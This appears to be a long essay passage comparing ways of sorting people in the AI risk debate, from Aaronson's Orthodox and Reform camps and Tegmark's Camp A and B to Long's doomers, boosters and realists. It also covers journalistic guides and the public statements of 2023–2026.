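Many of the objections were to the names. Critics on forums pointed out that "Orthodox" suggests obedience to tradition, while "Reform" suggests mending something broken. They also disliked Aaronson's phrase "We Reform AI-riskers", because he had placed himself in the more flattering group in the same post that invented both. Aaronson told Kokotajlo that he had never argued Reform was right and had only indicated which way he leaned. But he agreed with the Reform group and not with the Orthodox one, and Kokotajlo found his description of the Orthodox group inaccurate.

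The joke also helped the critics Aaronson was answering. One reader praised the comparison with Judaism for showing that both sides were wrong, arguing that neither gods nor the kind of AI risk people make careers of worrying about exists. A researcher who liked the joke suggested calling the groups Asimovians and Turingites. Others preferred to name the technical dispute over whether dangerous systems will resemble present ones closely enough for present research to apply.

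A subtler objection, which did not depend on the words used, was that if an author presents two sets of beliefs as typical, people may drift towards whichever is closer to their own, simply because it comes to mind easily. This could happen even without hostility between the groups. The objector thought it would be especially harmful in a young field with many ideas still to explore. They conceded that beliefs about AI risk do correlate, and that Aaronson's two positions probably lay near the centres of two real clusters, but they wanted people to describe those clusters as broad, with many positions inside them.

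Defenders replied that outsiders think there is only one camp, so learning that there are two is an improvement. One compared the list to a set of personality types, which helps people who had assumed that everyone thinks as they do, and harms them only if they refuse to learn anything more detailed. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* support the first argument, since the interviewer concluded from them that the field is more split than outsiders may infer.

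A sceptical reader of Aaronson's blog had assumed that most safety researchers were Orthodox and was relieved to learn about the others. In the same comment, the reader called the Orthodox fearmongering cavemen and judged them a far greater threat to civilization than AI. Aaronson's list corrected the reader's mistaken belief about the field, but it also gave the reader a name for the people to dislike. The reader had probably disliked them already, since the comment blamed the media for showing too many of them.

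Aaronson soon used "Reform" without setting it against an opposing camp. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a set of slides for a talk, Aaronson (2023) placed it beside AI ethics and AI alignment and advised starting wherever progress is possible, whatever one is worried about. A person with Orthodox forecasts could follow this advice when choosing research problems. He had also told Filan that the Orthodox themselves make a strong case for practical work, because people who can't stop a chatbot from giving advice on bombs have little hope of aligning a superhuman AI.

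People can also move between camps whose definitions stay the same. Aaronson said in the interview that he and Yudkowsky had "switched positions" on the value of safety research. Yudkowsky had spent decades urging people to work on it and now seemed to despair, while Aaronson had kept his distance and now found it promising. Filan objected that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try.

### Tegmark's Camp A and Camp B

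Tegmark, a professor at MIT, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of March 2023. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised its own statement in 2023, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the October statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

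Tegmark promoted the statement in a forum post called "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" He wrote that people who consider themselves part of the community had increasingly split into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply written soon afterwards, quotes his definitions. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They argue that someone will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it is better if their own company or country gets there first. People in Camp B oppose any such race, because they fear that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, bring tyranny or cause extinction.

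Tegmark contrasted the 2025 statement with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated purpose was partly to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed it, although the most powerful people at AI companies had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. Tegmark said that both camps had signed the extinction statement, and that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates" them. He had offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none had signed.

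Tegmark also said that the camps differed on regulation, with Camp A tending to favour voluntary commitments by companies and Camp B wanting binding safety standards like those for medicines, aircraft and restaurants. His claim that views on superintelligence and regulation go together is testable, because someone could consistently want to build superintelligence first and still support binding rules.

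Tegmark drew this distinction because people already used a worse one. Most people he met, including senior decision-makers, thought that everyone was either for AI or against it, and they would ask him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". Camp B fits neither label, since its members can welcome AI that cures diseases or raises productivity and object only to superintelligence that nobody can show to be safe. The distinction is therefore informative to people who know only boomers and doomers, but most of Tegmark's readers already knew that they disagreed about racing, so it mainly gave them names for the two sides.

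A signature is also a poor guide to a person's camp, because some people declined to sign for reasons other than wanting to win a race. Tegmark admitted that working for an AI company does not determine which camp someone is in, and said that an employee of one top company would have signed if they had not feared the professional consequences. Someone at OpenAI replied that colleagues who wanted to sign should do so and would not suffer for it. This person had declined because, in their view, nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and a ban might drive development into secrecy and so make it more dangerous. Another reader would happily have signed if scientific agreement had been the only condition, but distrusted public opinion as a way to make such a decision.

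### The argument over naming two sides

The first objection in the discussion was mild. A regular member of the forum thought Tegmark had found a real distinction that people needed to keep in mind, but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence" and thought the title made this worse. The member would have accepted a post that pointed out a major disagreement and asked people to act on it, but objected that Tegmark asked them to think in terms of sides, when they could have debated a specific belief and kept their identities small, as Paul Graham advised.

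One person replied that politeness had been hiding a serious conflict. As long as everyone counted as "the AI safety community", people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who were building it appeared to be allies. This person said that members of Camp A are not immoral just for holding their view, but that if their plan is likely to kill everyone, others have to say plainly that the two plans are different, and sometimes have to fight or shame people to get what they want.

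Another participant, TsviBT, argued that Camp A's position was a stance in a conflict as well as a view, and that treating it as one more nuanced opinion was like doing the same for statisticians who had argued against the link between smoking and cancer. This point is stronger for some members of Camp A than for others. A company that spends billions on building superintelligence is acting on its position, and listing its reasons does not stop it. But an academic who thinks a race is unavoidable is only making a forecast, which could change if governments began to cooperate.

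The reply to TsviBT was a tactical argument that people who want caution would do well in a discussion and badly in a fight, because they have good arguments but are in the minority. Its example was climate change in the United States, where public doubt grew even as the evidence strengthened, because the question had become a matter of identity.

A critic called this a weak comparison. Climate change is not a partisan issue in most countries, and it is unclear how much polarization has slowed the response to it. People who use the example are also explaining an international problem through the politics of one country. Another participant thought countries could make progress on climate change despite polarization because it had turned out easier to solve than many had feared. The participant thought AI would be different if safety turned out to be expensive and needed government support.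 The comparison shows that a technical question can become partisan, but not that naming two camps makes this happen, or how much damage partisanship would do to AI policy.

Several people said they belonged in neither camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark did not seem to understand a position that was roughly to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible company to stop on its own. Another agreed that nobody should race but thought competition made the race extremely hard to stop. A third leaned towards Camp B but worked on making Camp A's systems less deadly, as a last line of defence.

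Members of Camp B also disagree with each other. Some never want anyone to build superintelligence, and others want to wait until it is safe. Defenders of the typology answered that both groups recommend a halt for now and can argue about the rest afterwards. They gave PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI, three organisations that campaign against the race, as examples. This is a good defence of the category, because it groups people by their next step without implying that they agree about everything. The defence has limits, though, since someone who eventually wants a safe superintelligence might oppose measures that would prevent it forever.

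A member of a forum for effective altruists soon applied the label to people Tegmark had not mentioned. After reading his post, the member concluded that most of the effective altruism movement was in Camp A and "on the wrong side of history", and no longer identified with it. Another member answered with a poll of the forum. Of the 39 votes, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for some kind of pause immediately, 21% for a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached, and only 5% for accelerating AI in a safe American laboratory. The first member replied that the poll did not represent the people with money and power. That may be true, but the original claim was about most of the movement. The reply describes a gap between leaders and members like the one Converse found in political parties.

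### Sorting plans instead of people

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* kept Tegmark's distinction but applied it to plans. Plan 1 is to seek international cooperation to stop the race, and to build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can support both, just as someone can campaign for fire regulations and buy an extinguisher. The writer, who is pessimistic about alignment, thought Plan 2 received much more money, and that even people who placed more hope in Plan 2 could therefore do more good by helping Plan 1.

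This describes the annoyed researcher's position far better than "Camp A" or "Camp B" does. But the plans can conflict. One commenter pointed out that people who expect the race to continue, and who think their own company takes alignment more seriously than its rivals, have a reason to speed up. A company that works on Plan 2 by building ever more powerful models makes Plan 1 harder, even if it says it supports cooperation.

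The writer then sorted people anyway, by their motives. "Type 2" people sincerely want to help humanity and work on Plan 2. "Type 3" people want status, and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. The writer feared that asking "which side are you on?" would push Type 2 people closer to their Type 3 colleagues and make them reluctant to support Plan 1 in public. This prediction is more specific than a general warning about tribes, and it is plausible because the two types often work in the same companies.

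No one would describe themselves as Type 3, because that would mean admitting to self-deception. Members of Tegmark's Camp A might at least accept its name. Much of the discussion under the post became an argument about who was sincere, and one participant asked another whether they were denying the conflict as a deliberate strategy. The other had met people working on Plan 2 who seemed entirely sincere, and said that the same person could have any mix of bias and honest disagreement.

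That participant then listed questions on which these people were unconvinced. Some were technical, such as whether it will be hard to build an AI that accepts correction, how likely a sudden leap in ability is, and whether an AI would be at least slightly kind. Others were political, such as whether a long pause would become unstable, whether a clumsy one would create a bureaucracy that stifles innovation, and whether world leaders would agree to one only after a frightening demonstration. The participant leaned towards Camp B but was not more than 75% confident about any of the technical questions. This list is much more useful than either typology to someone who wants to change a colleague's mind, because each item is a possible crux.

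A 2026 forum essay made a broader case against dividing people. Its author argued that encouraging enmity increases the risk from AI, because two groups who expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try. Even a true statement can encourage enmity. Someone who believes that two leaders hate each other can decline to discuss it, mention it to a friend or announce it on social media, and announcing it makes reconciliation hardest. As an example, the author cited a post in which Yudkowsky warned American officials that the heads of AI companies would discard them once they had served their purpose.

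Readers of the essay objected that some hostility is already one-sided, and that if one group is planning to harm another, a warning may cause less damage than silence. One person said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies". One reply was that critics can condemn what people do without condemning who they are, by saying that building superintelligence is terrible and must stop without calling the builders murderers. The reasoning was that people who accept that description may decide they have no reputation left to protect, and others may stop trying to talk to them. Nobody in the discussion had data on how people behave when accused. The experiments on American voters suggest that descriptions of a hostile opponent increase dislike, but they did not study people under accusation.

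### Taking a position and joining a side

Much of the quarrel over Tegmark's post comes from his asking for two things at once. Signing the 2025 statement means taking a position on one question, whether to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met. In the title of his post, however, he asks readers to join a side. This has the same drawback that critics found in the word "doomer", which is that changing one's mind means leaving a group. Other people will also assume that members of a side share opinions on regulation, China and the motives of company executives.

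Asking people to take a position can still suggest a side. One person who signed the statement received an email the next day urging supporters to take back the future from "Big Tech". The signer thought this populism would put off undecided people at large technology companies, who might agree with every word of the statement.

Tegmark also offered a way to coordinate that did not depend on camps. He invited employees who feared the consequences of signing to promise privately that they would sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. Suppose ten employees of one company want to sign, but each will sign only if at least four of the others do. Nobody wants to go first, so nobody signs, and the company appears united against the statement. If all ten send Tegmark their promises, he can see that everyone's condition is met and publish the ten names together. This works even if the ten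 agree about nothing else, but it requires an exact text and a trusted person to count the promises.

The best political argument for camps is that one statement is rarely enough, because a campaign needs people who will turn up again for the next bill. Someone who joins Camp B learns that PauseAI and ControlAI want the same next step, and a politician learns that voters support it. Tegmark compared the vagueness of the 2025 statement to the early stage of campaigns against child pornography, when people agreed on the need for a ban and lawyers worked out the definitions later. A broad camp can build support before the details are settled. The argument is weaker when the disagreement is about the details, as it was for the person at OpenAI who feared secret development.

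A public position can also be attributed to people who never took it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because of its flaws but was glad at first that it existed. He now considers that a mistake. He writes that people have for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, claiming that they must have wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now, which is usually false. He thinks the letter also weakened the effect of the extinction statement, which asked for less.

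### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 of them asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the statement and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed it.

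Tegmark's typology predicted that people racing to build superintelligence would prefer to regulate themselves. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that these employees were asking governments to become involved because no company believed it could slow down alone without falling behind. Their position is close to that of the researcher who complained in 2025 of fitting neither camp. In the terms of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, the signatories were supporting preparations for Plan 1 while working on Plan 2 or on more powerful models.

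Tegmark could reply that nothing had changed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text does not ask for a stop or a pause, so a company could sign it without slowing down. The list of names also supports his remark about fear. When akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though the statement was mild and some of their chief executives or chief scientists had signed. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330.

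The next statement was directed at Amodei's own company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It says that Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

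Tegmark, Soares, Gary Marcus and leaders of PauseAI signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the pro-acceleration "e/acc" movement under the name Beff Jezos, and Émile Torres, who helped to coin TESCREAL and is listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

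Each of the five statements divided people in a different place:

| Statement | What it asked people to endorse | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in the largest training runs | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk | The heads of the top AI companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Critics of the companies, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | |
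| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | More than 50,000 people from across politics | The heads of the leading American AI companies, when Tegmark wrote |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Building the means to slow AI down | Over 1,200 employees of rival companies | Outsiders, because it was a statement by company employees |
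| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejecting Anthropic's claim to be safe and its bid for power | Safety researchers, ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists | |

The same people have not ended up together every time, as they would have if fixed camps explained their choices. Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the 2025 one. In 2026 he called for the means to slow AI down, and was then targeted by people who had called for much the same thing. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also treats the companies' recent warnings as a call to coordinate a slowdown. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) rejects the theory that the warnings are a scheme to keep smaller rivals out of the market.

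The list of signatories to the MisAnthropic Statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records who signed but not how many accelerationists refused or never saw the text. A few well-known names can make a coalition look broad whether or not their groups support it. People can also oppose the same company for opposite reasons.

The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety's complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist could read the same phrase as a charge that Anthropic wants strict rules that would burden its competitors, a popular theory that Alexander rejects. The signatories have therefore agreed on a judgement of Anthropic without having to agree on whether there should be more or less regulation.

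That still counts against a typology that assigns every opinion to a camp, because people's views of a particular company do not follow from their views on how fast to build AI. But it is poor evidence about policy, because the statement does not commit its signatories to supporting any law. Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI could all sign it and then campaign against each other over a pause.

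## Guides that sort the AI debate for newcomers

Aaronson and Tegmark wrote for readers who already knew most of the people they were sorting. Other typologies are for outsiders, such as voters, officials and new reporters, who want to know why experts who all think AI matters keep attacking each other. The case for sorting people into camps is strongest for these readers, because they know too little for a crude scheme to mislead them much.

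### The three-sided debate

In a 2023 forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, Adam David Long divided experts by what they worry about most. "Doomers" fear that AI will end the world. "Boosters" fear that panic and regulation will stop AI from saving the world. "Realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI.

Long had noticed that many discussions went wrong in the same way. Two people agree that AI poses serious risks the public doesn't understand. One then says that extinction matters more than anything else, the other says that extinction is science fiction and a distraction from propaganda and unfair loan decisions, and soon each accuses the other of wasting time. Listeners who expect two sides, as in arguments about abortion or gun control, cannot see why apparent allies are fighting. Long's explanation was that there are three sides, and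 that on almost every important issue two of them oppose the third. He illustrated this with three motions that people might debate:

| Motion | Doomers | Realists | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses an existential threat | For | Against | Against |
| Too much regulation is a bigger threat than too little | Against | Against | For |
| Something like AGI is likely within five years | For | Against | For |

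Each of Long's three groups is alone on one motion, so the groups can't be arranged on a single line from most to least worried. On such a line, any question that separates the more worried from the less worried would put the middle group on the same side as one of its neighbours, so the middle group would never be alone. The two-against-one splits are not informative by themselves, because three groups that answer yes or no and don't all agree always split that way.

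### Why LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team

Long's main example was a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Long thought LeCun and Mitchell both argued well, but he struggled to fit their arguments together until he thought of LeCun as a booster and Mitchell as a realist.

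Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarised the speakers' answers question by question. LeCun and Mitchell gave mostly the same answers for different reasons:

| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose an existential threat? | No, we will keep it under control | No, the idea is science fiction |
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
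| Could malicious people use AI to cause such a catastrophe? | No, good people will have better AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| Would a superintelligence seek power? | No, we will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| What is wrong with taking the threat seriously? | It holds back innovation | It distracts from present risks |

The speakers' pre-debate interviews with The Hub show the same contrast. LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, a hard engineering problem that nobody could have solved in 1930, before the engines existed. Mitchell said that AI systems are tools without desires, and that news reports exaggerate their independence. She cited a story that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots, when a human had prompted it throughout and typed everything in.

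Although Mitchell and LeCun both opposed the motion, Long's scheme predicts that Mitchell would be keener on regulation. She did tell The Hub that she was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI, while LeCun put his trust in engineers. The scheme also helps anyone who wants to change their minds. Evidence of rapid progress would weaken Mitchell's case but not LeCun's, since he already expected machines to surpass people eventually. Evidence that engineers cannot control their systems would be a bigger problem for LeCun.

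But neither speaker fits the label perfectly. Mitchell also warned that talk of extinction could make humanity miss some of AI's benefits, which is a booster's argument. LeCun called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and thought human-level AI would need components nobody had built yet. One of Long's readers therefore doubted that all boosters would support the motion about AGI within five years. But Bengio told The Hub that LeCun was among those who thought machines smarter than people could arrive in a few years.

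The division into two teams may also have affected the result. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterwards 64% did. The voting system had failed, so people sent their final votes by email, and the small change may mean nothing. But von Wendt, who supported Bengio and Tegmark and admitted his bias, speculated that LeCun had benefited from disagreeing with his teammate Mitchell, because she dismissed the danger completely and made him look moderate.

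### What Long's readers wanted to change

The most serious omission Long's readers found was the heads of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all said that AI might cause a catastrophe, but were building it anyway. Long agreed that this was a distinct view. He suggested there might be two kinds of booster, those who think a catastrophe is unlikely and those who think it is a real problem that developers will solve.

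His realists were also a strange mixture. Timnit Gebru and the scholar Kate Crawford fear the power of large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind fear America's foreign enemies, especially China. All four worry about AI and power, but someone who fears China may want American companies to grow stronger. One reader called it catastrophic to group US-China rivalry with the concerns of Gebru and Mitchell.

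Another reader objected that "realist" is biased in the group's favor. Long had wanted one short word that wouldn't offend the people it described, and "realist" was the least bad he could find.

Long came to think that he should have separated positions from people more carefully. A friend who read a draft had asked which box he belonged in, and he realised it depended on the day. He had also learned that Mitchell accepted existential risk as possible but gave it a low priority. His scheme works well as an account of three arguments people make about AI. A newcomer can use it to follow a debate without assuming that each speaker always makes the same argument. Long preferred fewer groups, despite the risk of oversimplifying, because he wanted to explain the basic dispute to smart friends and relatives.

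### Motives, company positions and social networks

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2023) divided the debate differently in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, using people's language as a clue to their motives. Their "doomsayers" talk about safety, their "reformers" about ethics or integrity, and their "warriors" about national security and competition with China.

Motives are hard to check, and a person's statements may fit a different group. Schneier and Sanders put Altman among the warriors because the rules he supported would be expensive for smaller competitors. But he had also signed the statement on extinction that May, so his language alone would make him a doomsayer. Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers and credit many of them with insight from experiencing discrimination. They describe the doomsayers as deeply invested in the power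 of their own inventions, and many of the warriors as interested in money. They have no group for people who sincerely expect AI to do great good. They put the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to speed AI up, among the warriors, though the remark they quote from him is not about war or China.

Three years later, eNCA published *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP. It describes a debate that has "hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle". AFP sorts people and companies by how fast they want to develop AI and how they present themselves in public. It puts Amodei among the doomers, with Bengio, Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The accelerationists include Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, with LeCun added at the end. The middle consists of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The guide leaves out AI ethics researchers and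 Narayanan and Kapoor, so a reader could conclude that the only moderates on AI are large companies protecting their interests. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day, uses Amodei and Huang to introduce the two sides.

Michel Justen wrote his guide for new AI journalists, who will have to decide whom to call and how to describe them. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, counts a group as a tribe only if its members:

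- regard AI as more than a new product or the subject of their job
- share basic beliefs about it
- feel some camaraderie
- share events, funders or online forums

The groups that qualify are AI safety, AI ethics, the accelerationists (now largely absorbed into a "Tech Right") and the populist base of Donald Trump's movement.

Justen's test is more reliable than guessing at motives because an outsider can check who attends a conference or who pays for it. The test also gives him a clear reason to leave out "AI as Normal Technology", which he describes as a well-known view that nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote. He excludes China hawks because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, and people use that aim to defend opposite policies. For instance, AI safety advocates want to keep advanced chips from China, while the Tech Right wants to sell them there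 so that the world comes to depend on American technology. But the test also excludes any view that many people hold without organising around it.

The guide also explains well how groups change and form alliances. In 1998, the young Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life", and he now wants to stop AI development. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to reject a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, had opposed the moratorium alongside the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. A scheme with one camp for regulation and one against would hide that Bannon and the senators came from different tribes and had different reasons.

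Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has spent more than $530 million on AI risk and plays a large part in the history he tells. He warns that a person's tribe does not reveal their exact beliefs, and asks readers to set aside the "tribal lens" after using it. But he does oversimplify some people's views. He thinks that AI ethics has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition against AI, which he calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network. A researcher who measures bias in facial recognition may not hate AI products or use Bluesky.

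The four guides agree about some people much more than others:

| Person | Long | Schneier and Sanders | AFP | Justen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Doomer | Doomsayer | Doomer | Supporter of AI safety |
| Timnit Gebru | Realist | Reformer | Not mentioned | Ethics |
| Marc Andreessen | Booster | Not mentioned | Accelerationist | Accelerationist, then Tech Right |
| Sam Altman | None at first, then a second kind of booster | Warrior | Cautious middle | None |
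| Dario Amodei | None at first | Not mentioned | Doomer | His company divides AI safety |

Bengio, Gebru and Andreessen are easy to place wherever they appear, which suggests that the guides describe something real. Altman and Amodei are harder to place, and newcomers have the most reason to want to understand them because they are the two people in the table who run leading AI companies.

### Stories and regulation

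Academics also use camps to explain where laws come from. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compare three narratives about AI risk and take one text to represent each: MIRI's statement of the problem, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. They examine what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people.

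Oldenburg and Papyshev sort texts rather than people, so they do not have to claim that any individual believes everything in a text. They accept that three texts cannot represent every position. Manifestos are also a biased sample, since people write them to rally supporters and leave out their doubts. None of the three texts represents the heads of AI companies who fear AI and build it anyway, or the position of "AI as Normal Technology".

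Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. MIRI expects extinction without an international halt, Andreessen expects prosperity only if markets are free, and DAIR expects injustice to continue unless communities resist. But almost every warning takes this form, so a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking would also count as a determinist. DAIR explicitly says that people can refuse to build a technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed future.

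Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same way of thinking in regulation. In 2023 an American executive order applied special rules to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They infer that officials assumed more computing power would bring more danger. They see a mixture of narratives at Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies both loss of control and present harms such as bias. These resemblances make the three narratives a convenient way to describe regulation, but so far the narratives do not explain it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they have not traced how any narrative reached the officials who wrote the rules. Officials may also have chosen a limit on computing power because it is easy to measure.

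### Two sides of one coin

In their book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doomers and boosters two sides of one coin. According to Voices of VR's summary, this is because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. A net.wars review, *The AI Con* (2025), adds that both ignore the harm AI is already doing. Eye magazine quotes Bender and Hanna's complaint that they see a rush to build larger models that use more energy, when people who worry about humanity's future ought to be campaigning to cut carbon emissions.

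Pairing those who warn about AI with those who promote it makes sense to people who doubt that AI is extraordinary. DeLong (2025), in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, called the pairing one of the great things about the book. He wrote that the statistician Cosma Shalizi regards language models as tools for sharing what people already know. To Shalizi, according to DeLong, Yudkowsky's warnings sound like a demand to lock up library catalogues before they go feral, and the boosters' claims are no more sensible. Yudkowsky and Andreessen look alike to such skeptics because of the shared assumptions that Ozy Brennan noticed.

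Bender and Hanna are right that most doomers and many boosters expect AI to become extremely powerful. The claim about inevitability is much weaker. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt development, which would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. Tegmark told The Hub that he speaks out because he still has hope. Even LeCun, whom Long and AFP class as an optimist, said that superintelligent machines will not just emerge on their own and that people will not build them if they turn out to be unsafe. The complaint about energy applies to companies that warn about AI while training ever larger models, but not to people who want that training to stop.

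The complaint that doomers' warnings help sell AI is more persuasive. Mitchell made it in 2023, when she said that calling a system powerful enough to destroy humanity is great marketing. The idea that such warnings also distract the public from present harms has less support, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed.

People in the debate have merged Long's three camps into two in all three possible ways. Bender and Hanna group doomers with boosters, which is reasonable if the question is how powerful AI will become. The Munk debate was about existential risk, so it grouped realists with boosters. Anyone who asks about regulation will group doomers with realists. A campaigner for stricter rules on AI companies may therefore see Yudkowsky as part of the industry's publicity after reading *The AI Con* first, but as an ally after starting with a vote on regulation.

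A forum essay called *Humanity's Gambit* led to an argument over this choice. Its author, who sympathises with the doomers, had been struck by the coin claim and wanted doomers, accelerationists and ethicists each to admit that the others might be right. One reader thought doomers and ethicists were already close, because if the doomers are right, humanity is spending its money on a doomsday machine, and ethicists would agree that the money should go to something useful. The author replied that doomers want some of that money for research on alignment, which ethicists consider a fictional problem, so the two groups also compete for funding. They could still support the same law while competing for grants.

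### Mapping questions instead of people

A multi-axis map has a scale for each disputed question and marks where a person stands on each one. Bristow and colleagues reproduce several attempts, including a list of axes adapted from Emma Bluemke and maps by Andrew Critch and Rob Bensinger, but knew of nobody who had tried to map the whole range of views.

One of Long's readers proposed three scales: how dangerous existential risk is, how much to worry about AI and power, and how hard it is to prevent a catastrophe. The reader thought Bengio was fairly concerned about both danger and power, while Yudkowsky was extremely concerned about danger but relaxed about power. The reader placed Altman close to Yudkowsky on both of these scales and thought they differed mainly because Altman believed catastrophe would be easier to prevent. Typologies often group Yudkowsky with Bengio instead and put Altman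 elsewhere.

Maps can also reveal people whom a list of camps overlooks. Another reader drew a chart with one axis for how fast AI is approaching AGI and one for how risky it is, and Long could not think of anyone who belonged in the slow and safe corner. This was because people who think AI doesn't matter much seldom join a debate about it, though the economist Robin Hanson was a possible exception. A writer who forms camps from the loudest voices will miss this group, which may include many ordinary people.

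The extra detail also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Placing 20 people in camps takes 20 judgements, but placing them on three scales takes 60. Someone objected that Yudkowsky only seems relaxed about power because he fears extinction so much more, and the reader who had placed him admitted having no special insight into his views. Von Wendt made a mistake of this kind in his table of the Munk debate, where he recorded Bengio's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio wrote to say that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt corrected the entry. Bengio could correct it more easily than he could have corrected the word "doomer" because it was a specific claim.

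Alex Chalmers organizes his essay for the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, around five disagreements. He poses each as a question, such as whether language models can be conscious or whether AI will replace workers or help them, and introduces people only as examples.

AFP calls Amodei a doomer. Chalmers reports that Amodei is unsure whether AI models are conscious, expects them to do the work of millions of scientists, and thinks AI could replace most workers but still leave everyone better off if governments share out the wealth. Altman, whom AFP put in a different group, agrees with him on that last point. New evidence is also easier to fit into a list of questions. The mathematical proofs of 2026 bear mainly on whether language models can make discoveries, and they do not require anyone to change their mind about consciousness or regulation.

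But a list of questions may not be neutral or complete. Chalmers's main example of someone who is optimistic that capability brings good values is a colleague at the Cosmos Institute. None of his five questions is about biased decisions or the power of AI companies, so his essay leaves out the concerns of AI ethics almost as completely as AFP's guide does.

The biggest disadvantage of Chalmers's approach is that readers must do much more work. Even if each of his five questions had only two answers, there would be 32 possible positions, compared with three in Long's scheme. The essay also does not explain who is likely to vote with whom. Chalmers observes at the end that some answers often go together. People who judge a mind by what it does tend to expect discoveries from language models, and people who favour precaution tend to doubt that intelligence brings good values. He attributes this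 to temperament but gives no data. If he is right, his readers may well start to form camps for themselves.

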